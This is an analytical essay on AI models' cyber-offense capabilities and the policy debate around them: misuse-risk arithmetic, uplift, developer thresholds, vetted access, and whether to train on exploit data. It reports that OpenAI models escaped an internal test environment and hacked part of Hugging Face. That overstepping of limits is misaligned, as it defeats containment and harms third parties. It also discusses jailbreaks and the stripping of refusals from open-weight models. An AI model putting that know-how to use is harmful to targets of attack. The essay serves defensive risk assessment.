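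Laboratories would have reason to train models on security even if coding were improving as fast as ever. The results of such training can be checked reliably, and it builds on skills the models already have and serves defenders and paying customers. Slower progress on simple coding tasks could still have led laboratories to put more effort into security than they otherwise would have. To find out, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each laboratory used for coding and security training, and what it gained from each.

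## How to judge whether the capability creates a misuse risk

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completed under conditions the testers chose, so it does not estimate how much harm someone could do with the model. That risk also depends on who wants to attack, what they could already do without the model, whether they can get access to it, what each attempt costs, how well the targets defend themselves and how quickly they patch. If a model's score on an exploit test doubles, breaches could multiply, or they could fall because defenders used the model first.

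Misuse means a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A model can also act outside its authority without a malicious user, which is a separate risk that needs different safeguards.

### From attempts to breaches

The harm from attacks over a given period is roughly

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per breach

and the chance of success is itself a product:

chance of success = P(attack works on an unpatched, unguarded target) × P(target is still unpatched) × P(defenders fail to stop it)

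For a zero-day, the target is always unpatched. Exploit tests and cyber ranges mostly measure whether an attack works on an unpatched, unguarded target.

A hypothetical example shows how much the other terms matter. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of companies and 2% succeed. A new model then makes attacks cheaper and somewhat more effective, and the companies later learn to patch faster.

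| Invented scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| With the model | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| With the model and faster patching | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |

The model adds 70 breaches. The higher success rate alone would have added 10, and the extra attempts alone would have added 40. The other 20 occur because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. A benchmark would measure the higher success rate but not the increase in attempts, which matters more here.

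Faster patching then prevents 60 breaches without changing the model's capability, so its benchmark score would stay the same. There are still more breaches than the 20 at the start, and to get back to that number the companies would have to cut the success rate to about 0.67%.

The model's effect is larger than the ten extra breaches at the end, because faster patching would have reduced breaches even without the model. If faster patching cuts the success rate by two-thirds in either case, attackers without the model would have managed about 7 breaches, and the model accounts for the other 23.

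Published tests cover some of these terms well and others hardly at all.

| Term | What tests measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | How often a model refuses harmful requests | How many people want to attack, and how skilled they are |
| Attempts | Time, tokens and money per run | The cost of choosing targets and profiting from a breach |
| Attack works on an unpatched, unguarded target | Success on exploit tests and cyber ranges | Unusual software, and networks with real users |
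| Target is still unpatched | How quickly a model can turn a published fix into an exploit | How quickly each organisation installs the fix |
| Defenders fail to stop it | Automated protection, in the newest ranges | People who watch the network and respond |
| Loss per breach | Almost nothing | What the attacker steals or destroys, and how long recovery takes |

### What a model adds for an attacker

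Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available:

uplift = result with the model − result with existing tools

Most benchmarks test the model alone, so they measure neither quantity. A model could score highly on tasks that attackers already do with free software and add very little to what they can do. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses the related term "marginal risk" for threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack.

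The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers give some participants the model and others only existing resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well both groups do the same tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes such trials as an accepted method, but automated tests are much easier to repeat for every new model. A trial's results also apply only to people like its participants. A model that saves an expert no time may still help a beginner a lot, and a model that makes subtle mistakes may help experts more because they can catch them.

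Uplift can be large even if the model never completes an attack. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* criticises early tests for counting only fully autonomous successes, which hides progress on the hardest steps. Irregular sells evaluations and so benefits from demand for more detailed ones, but arithmetic supports the point. Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 hours, 80 of them spent on the exploit. A model that cuts those 80 hours to 8 lets the expert attack about 3.6 times as many targets in the same time, even if the model scores zero on tests that require a complete attack.

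Irregular's larger concern is that many organisations are safe only because skilled attackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees may have weak defences, but the few people able to break in have more valuable targets. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

If an attempt takes $20,000 of expert labour and succeeds one time in ten, only targets worth more than $200,000 are attractive. If a model cut the cost to $500, targets worth more than $5,000 would be. These figures are invented, but real computing costs are already low. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model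 did not get as far. An attacker still has to pick targets, avoid arrest and turn access into money, and a model may not make those jobs much cheaper.

### Racing the patch

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users can install it, which gives attackers a chance to turn the fix into an exploit first. The time available to attackers is

exposure = time until users install the fix − time to build the exploit

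A model that builds exploits faster therefore increases exposure even if updates arrive as quickly as ever.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this at Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. Working offline and without human help, the model built exploits for six recent versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The same approach failed on Chrome, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, think better prompting or a stronger model could change that.

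The experiment is closer to a real threat than most benchmarks because it used current software and a model that its developer can't withdraw. The $1,000 would also only have to be spent once, since the same exploit works on everyone who has not yet updated. But Lee did not test how many people an attacker could lure to the page, or how soon somebody would notice.

Patching speed varies so much between organisations that an average is misleading. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the UK's NCSC considers it almost certain that a divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that are more vulnerable. The same model could pose little risk to a bank that updates within a day but a serious risk to a hospital with old equipment.

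### Where laboratories draw the line

Leading developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or restrict the model's use. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as of January 2026, and OpenAI's definition of Critical was the same in September. The table paraphrases three developers' thresholds and lists which parts of the chain from capability to harm each one includes.

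| Threshold | What the model can do | Parts of the chain mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Attempts, defences |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, write zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Defences |
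| Anthropic, cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example with new zero-day exploit chains or large intrusions that are hard to detect | Uplift, detection, loss |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Uplift, loss |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so tests can come close to settling whether a model has reached them. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a statement about risk. No capability test could settle whether a model has reached it, because that depends on how many people would attack and how well their targets defend themselves. Anthropic's threshold falls in between, and whether a model has reached it depends largely on how Anthropic's staff interpret "significantly".

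A model could therefore count as dangerous under one framework but not another. A model that writes excellent zero-day exploits would meet OpenAI's Critical definition even if attackers had cheaper ways to do the same damage. A cheap, mediocre model used by thousands of criminals could add severe harm while falling far short of that definition.

Other members' thresholds include details that these three lack. Amazon specifies that the baseline is publicly available research and tools, and that the person who benefits has an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Meta's zero-day threshold is the only one in the collection that accounts for patching speed, since it applies to vulnerabilities that a model can exploit before defenders find and fix them.

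The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. It also acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" uplift or agreed on what counts as state-of-the-art security. The frameworks generally contain little about state-backed expert groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it. There is also no settled way to count a small uplift shared by many attackers. In the invented example, breaches more than quadruple even though no single attacker becomes much more dangerous.

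### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof that the model was Critical, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

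Within a month, OpenAI had what it considered proof. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designates Astra as the company's first Critical model. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It developed a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. During a benchmark of 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws, it also discovered and used two zero-days.

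This is strong evidence of skill, because Astra cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the exact definition, which requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described results for one browser, one operating system and V8, and evidently judged that the ability would carry over to other systems. That is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software.

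Independent evidence for the definition's other condition, novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal, came in December. Constantin reports that AISI considers the success of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the Zero Energy range consistent with the Critical rating. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

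OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on a different claim, that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. The published evidence for this is thinner. In tests that tried to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A determined attacker would try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through would be

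1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

for Astra and over 99% for Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The chance of getting past every layer may therefore be much lower, but the announcement gives no figure for it.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and launch for several weeks. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access over the following week. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

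OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on 5 November, as Critical. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the system card of 17 November gives both GPT-6.2 models the same rating. OpenAI had therefore given four models its highest rating in eleven weeks. The rating can still trigger safeguards, but it no longer shows which of the newest models is the most dangerous.

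### Errors in both directions

Cyber ranges probably overstate what a model could do to a well-run company, because no one actively defends them. Thesis9 points out that the Zero Energy result therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The range also had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also a simpler network to cross.

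The missing defenders could matter a great deal. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The attack would then get through with probability

0.95³² ≈ 19%

so a model that always completes the undefended range would succeed about one time in five. The 5% is invented, and a real team would notice some steps far more easily than others. A fast model also gives the team less time to react. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours, less than a night during which a small company may have nobody on duty.

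Other weaknesses make tests understate ability. Refusals can look like failures, as they did in OpenAI's biology test. Evaluators may also do too little elicitation, the search for the prompts, tools and budget that bring out a model's best performance. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Attackers who care about one target can spend months tuning their setup, which evaluators with many models to test may not have time to do.

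These errors don't cancel out predictably, but they affect how much we can learn from a result. It is reassuring when a model fails a generous test, with no defenders, a large budget and safeguards switched off, and alarming when it succeeds on a small budget against realistic defences. Zero Energy was a success in a partly generous test, so there is little doubt about the models' skill, but it is still very uncertain how they would fare against a company with a good security team.

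### What attackers have done so far

Evidence from real attacks avoids the problems of simulation, but it is often incomplete. In April 2025, Guo and colleagues reviewed the published evidence for each stage of an attack and sorted it by whether AI's effect appeared only in research, in a few real cases or on a large scale. Most AI-driven attacks on software were confined to research, but attacks on people, including phishing messages and fraud with cloned voices, were already widespread. They also found that most incident reports describe the final damage and not the steps that led to it, so it is rarely clear what AI contributed.

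State-linked attackers have apparently gone further since then. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts two cases. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported what Booz Allen calls the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. In August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a US government contractor that argues for faster investment in AI for attack and defence, so it has an interest in making these cases seem dramatic. Its account of the August case is also second-hand. Even if both accounts are accurate, they show that attackers used AI but not that it gave them uplift, because nobody knows how many of the same targets a human team would have breached.

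Criminals seem to use AI mostly for jobs they already did. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw evidence in September that attackers were using it to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had not seen an increase in zero-day use, and he suspects that criminals don't need zero-days while years-old flaws still work on so many systems. On this view, a model's ability to find new flaws currently adds little for ordinary criminals. That could change if organisations patched the old flaws and attackers had to look for new ones.

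Some observers grew more worried in October 2026, when researchers disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software such as GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes this "Black October" as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But disclosures don't show that anyone exploited the flaws, and they also increase when defenders look harder. Reports that emergency responders were overstretched are closer to evidence of harm, though Lambert thinks they could equally mean that the system was working. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers that industry a poor indicator because it has been hacked so often.

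The record of misuse is also more likely to leave out cases involving open-weight models. A developer can monitor how customers use a closed model and report abuse, but nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's own computers. A lack of documented cases with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions until 2027, mainly by improving existing techniques, with few wholly new kinds of attack. That fits what has happened so far. If the forecast is right, the factor to watch may be the number of attempts, which benchmarks do not measure.

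### Why the cause matters for spread

Whether the capability comes mainly from scale or from data affects how many people will be able to misuse it. If it comes mainly from scale, only organisations that can afford an enormous training run can create it. If it comes mainly from targeted training, many more could take an open-weight model, train it on good security tasks and get something similar. ITPro reports the NCSC's view that only "highly capable state actors" will have the resources to build their own offensive models, while most attackers will use existing ones. That forecast would be much less likely to hold if data matters more than scale.

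Both halves of this argument have weaknesses. Good data can be as scarce as computing power, because a laboratory can keep its best security tasks secret. Scale limits only who can train a model. Once a developer publishes a large model's parameters, an attacker needs only enough hardware to run it. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, and no one can recall the copies.

The time it takes open-weight models to catch up is therefore a practical measure of spread, whatever the cause. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag at four to seven months, based on two comparisons. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated, that lag means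 the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

The AI Security Institute warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The institute also did little to tune the setup for these models, so they may look slightly weaker than they are.

A later estimate suggests that open-weight models are taking longer to match the jump. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index to compare models in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The estimates also use different methods,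 so the lag may not have grown since summer, but open-weight models had evidently not caught up with Mythos Preview after half a year.

Tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, suggest that the ability to write full exploits spreads more slowly than general skills. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found the model well below the newest closed ones. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for leading US models. It never managed to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 flaws, while the US models did so on 20. Yet Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 and Beam at command-line work, so strong general skills had evidently not given it the ability to write full exploits.

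One explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit results is that it lacked the right training data. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that the results fit the accusation. This may be because Anthropic's public models write a lot of ordinary code but usually refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would learn from few examples of exploits. If so, distillation spreads ordinary coding skill faster than exploit skill. But the accusation remains unproven, and too little security training would have the same effect without any distillation.

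Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* instead attributes the shortfall more to unreliability over long operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks, than to missing security knowledge. More records of past flaws would do little to fix that unreliability, but better general training for long tasks would, and every developer of open-weight models has commercial reasons to provide it. If Irregular is right, the capability will spread through ordinary competition even if nobody shares an exploit corpus.

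Lee's Firefox experiment shows that open-weight models have begun to catch up with closed models in one kind of exploit development, in which the published fix reveals where the flaw is. For harder work, a lag of six or seven months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to use the closed models first. Defenders can update a browser many times in that period, but they can't replace a factory's control system.

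## Whether developers should train on exploit data

Training on exploit data makes a model more useful both for fixing software and for attacking it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that developers should do it anyway, under strict limits. The paper considers a criminal who wants money, has good AI agents and mainly lacks skilled labour. The agents don't need to be expert hackers, because thousands of cheap attempts can be profitable even if most of them fail. The paper concludes that defenders need their own attacking agents to predict such attacks and fix the weak points beforehand.

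### Will attackers get such models anyway?

Zhuo and colleagues consider AI-driven attacks inevitable because attackers can run open-weight models, remove the refusals with a little extra training, or build their own systems. Events since they wrote in February support this view. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 (83.8%), according to the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai. Attackers may not even need to remove the safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, helps with exploit development with its safeguards in place.

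Even if the capability would arrive anyway, it may arrive later, and a delay gives defenders time to patch. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, far below Mythos 5's 78.0%, and open-weight models have generally been some months behind on cyber tasks.

The argument may also be partly self-fulfilling. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, attackers have a capable open-weight model partly because American developers trained the models it was distilled from, though no single developer could have prevented that by holding back.

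Criminals might avoid AI agents because the agents are unreliable and easy to detect. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first and still made money at scale. This argument is convincing for crimes with thousands of victims, but less so for spying, where one mistake can expose the whole operation.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders have already gained a lot from these models. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and a critical one in Brotli, a popular compression tool, and that the owners have patched them.

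The main objection is that patching lags behind discovery. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and found that the median patch took 19 days to reach users in a new release, which is fast for the industry. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. If models find 500 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 300, there will be 2,400 known but unfixed flaws after a year, and a list of them would be very valuable to a thief.

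Stopping the search would not remove the flaws, though, and an attacker with a similar model could still find them. The objection is therefore a better reason to spend more on patching than to avoid the training. It also hardly applies to unreleased software, where a company can fix the flaws it finds before any customer is exposed.

A backlog makes it more important to know which flaws are dangerous. Zhuo and colleagues argue that existing detection methods find vulnerabilities but are poor at predicting how attackers would use them. A model that can write exploits can directly test how a flaw could be used. OpenAI credits specialised training for GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on a test that included judging severity.

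However, defenders often don't need a full exploit, because a proof of concept is usually enough to confirm a memory error and check the fix. Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, came close to Mythos 5 at finding crashes. Exploit training therefore helps defenders mostly with ranking flaws and with attacks that combine several of them. Specialists could do this work with a restricted model.

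### Public records and usable skill

Supporters of training can also point out that the records are already public, so a model that learns from them reveals no secrets. Critics answer that the records are hard to use without a model, because an attacker has to find the right one, understand the patch, reproduce the flaw and write the exploit. A trained model can do much of this for someone who lacks the skill.

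The public record is also far from a good training set. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that data on complex real-world attacks are hard to obtain, partly because releasing them may raise ethical issues. The argument that exploit data are already public therefore justifies leaving CVE records in pretraining text, but it is a weak defence of building thousands of practice environments with working exploits, which attackers could not simply download.

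### Imitation, theft and escape

A developer that succeeds with exploit training shows its rivals that the training is worth paying for. Imitators may not need a bigger model. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs even though it has the same base model as GLM-5. He concludes that training done after the base model is built matters more than the model's architecture, though that training was not necessarily in security. The argument that success encourages imitation was stronger before 2026. OpenAI has since announced several models with cyber training, so rivals would learn little from one more success.

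A more lasting problem is that outsiders can steal a model's parameters, distil its answers or get around its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These inputs defeat a model's refusals on many kinds of request. The developer of a closed model can at least fix such weaknesses.

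The model can also do damage during development. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. Johnson reports that OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of this incident, to teach it not to touch anything without permission.

That incident bears on the limits that Zhuo and colleagues attach to their proposal. Developers would measure the offensive ability of each version and use the result to decide where it may run. They would not release attacking agents, and would run them only in audited cyber ranges, cut off from the internet, with tamper-evident logs of every action. They would use the findings to train and release separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws.

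The Hugging Face incident shows that even a leading laboratory can fail to contain its models. A released agent probably could not be purely defensive, because a model that can find and diagnose a flaw already has much of what an attacker needs. OpenAI's programme is looser than the proposal, since approved customers can use the attacking model itself.

### What the dispute over scale and data changes

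Zhuo and colleagues say that filtering exploits out of the training data fails because attacks draw on general reasoning and coding. If that were the whole truth, training on exploits would add little either. A simple model makes the connection clearer:

net benefit of training = δ · [D − ℓ · (1 − s) · H]

Here δ is the ability that the training adds, D is the value of each unit of ability to defenders, and H is the harm each unit would do if every attacker had it and none had an alternative. A share ℓ of attackers can use the model, and a share s of those attackers would have had an equally good model anyway.

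Suppose D is 1, H is 4 and s is 0.5. If the developer releases the model openly, ℓ is 1 and the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1, so the training does more harm than good. If vetting keeps out 90% of attackers, ℓ falls to 0.1 and the bracket is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If s rises to 0.8 because good open-weight models are common, the bracket is 0.2 even with open release, so the training does slightly more good than harm. These numbers are invented, and the real values would change as defenders patch.

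The dispute over scale and data is about the size of δ, which multiplies the whole bracket and so affects how much the decision matters but not which choice is better. If general ability supplies nearly all of a model's cyber capability, δ is close to zero, and neither excluding exploit data nor training on it achieves much. If data matters a lot, both the benefit to defenders and the danger from attackers are large, and access becomes the important question.

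### Four policies

| Policy | Cost to defenders | What it denies attackers | What it assumes about scale and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and release openly | Very little, since anyone can use and adapt the model | Nothing | Attackers can get the ability elsewhere, whichever input supplies it |
| Train and restrict access to vetted users | Delays, checks and the exclusion of some legitimate users | Direct use, until someone copies or matches the model | Data adds a lot, and rivals cannot easily reproduce it |
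| Leave exploit data out | Weaker ranking and testing of difficult flaws | Only what the data would have added | Data supplies something that general ability does not |
| Actively reduce the ability | Weaker security work, and possibly weaker coding | More than exclusion, if the reduction lasts | Developers can separate hacking from general coding skill |

Open release puts the least burden on defenders, who need nobody's permission. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web. Lambert, who has long defended open models, argued in autumn 2026 that an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up attacks without bringing a new level of danger. He pointed out that little had visibly changed a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters. After October's wave of disclosures, he largely kept this view but said he was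 nervous about it.

Developers can make an open release look safer than it is by comparing it only with other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders relative to comparable open-weight models. This comparison is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can miss gains that accumulate over many. If each of ten releases in a row is 5% more capable than the one before, no single step looks important, but together they raise capability by 63%.

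A short delay in releasing a model's parameters does not change much. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is less than the 19 days a typical Firefox patch took to reach users, and attackers can remove the controls from a downloaded model.

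A developer whose customers mostly want help with programming loses little by leaving exploit data out of training. Judging by Opus 5 and Beam, the omission probably makes a model somewhat worse at writing exploits and affects little else. Users can also give the model some of the missing material while it works.

Developers can go further and actively reduce a model's hacking skill, but the reduction may be fragile. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.7, with unclear results. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that edits to a model's internal representations hold up in unfamiliar situations. If hacking skill is a by-product of understanding code, a developer who tries to remove it would either damage that understanding or only hide the skill.

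In the simple model, reduction makes δ negative, so it is worthwhile only when the bracketed term is also negative, which may be the case for a model that anyone can use. A developer can therefore reasonably limit hacking skill in its public models and develop it in a restricted one. Anthropic may be doing something close to this with its Opus and Mythos models.

### Vetted access in practice

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the owner or from someone planning an attack. Refusals can't separate the two because the wording is the same, so OpenAI tries to do it by vetting the person making the request.

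Since August, OpenAI has had two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red gives them the models with special cyber training. Applicants have to prove their identity and declare that their work is authorised, and OpenAI monitors what they do. In September, it also began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts, because an attacker who steals an approved account doesn't need to pass the checks.

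With many accounts, some thefts are almost certain. If 1,000 accounts each have a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

But OpenAI can detect and close a stolen account, and the thief still doesn't have the model's parameters. Vetting can therefore limit misuse even if some attackers regularly get past it.

Restrictions on cyber use burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates on leading models. An approval process is probably easier for a large company than for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, although attackers may target both.

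Vetted users also have to trust the developer. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The dispute matters because records of experts at work are a scarce kind of security data.

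### Would closing the databases help?

Restricting the public databases would be a more drastic way to keep vulnerability data out of training. Public disclosure exists because keeping flaws secret left users exposed. A software maker has less reason to fix a flaw its customers don't know about, and those customers can't install the patch, switch off the faulty feature or watch for attacks. The databases' shared identifiers also let companies confirm that they are talking about the same flaw.

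Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and allow time for a fix before publishing. OpenAI did this with flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8. It reported them to Google and described one publicly after Google had fixed it and assigned it a CVE identifier.

Closing the databases now would take little away from attackers. The old records have been widely copied, and existing models have already learned from them. CVE records are also among the less valuable kinds of training data. New patches for open-source software would still be public, and Lee's Firefox experiment showed that an open-weight model can build an exploit from a patch. Defenders, however, would lose the lists they use to check which of their systems need updating.

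A narrower restriction makes more sense. Researchers could delay publishing working exploits, and the inputs that trigger a flaw, until most users have updated. This would withhold the material most useful for training and for attacks, while still letting users learn that they need a patch. Defenders who use public exploits to test their own systems would lose out. Large developers would lose less, since their models can find new flaws to train on.

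### What governments did in 2026

The US government chose to share more information among defenders. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

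The order does not regulate what developers train on. It calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

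A capability threshold works the same way whether scale or data produced the capability, so the government does not have to settle that dispute. But the threshold could discourage developers that want to avoid a review from training on exploit data, if leaving it out keeps their models below the threshold.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a ban on their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said it was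 restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, and that this should not become the long-term default. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in July.

Critics call this a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that secret rules would let a president favour allies and punish opponents. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority. The White House disputes the description. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, an official said that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

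*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework by August. The administration had still not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the list of models it covers was unclear. The NSA has a key role in the tests and wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

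These measures amount to government-supervised vetting, and they work best on closed models from American companies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these risks only at certain chokepoints. A US rule could delay Mythos 5, but GLM-5.3 would remain available. Stricter rules for American models may lead defenders to rely more on foreign open-weight models, which attackers can use too.
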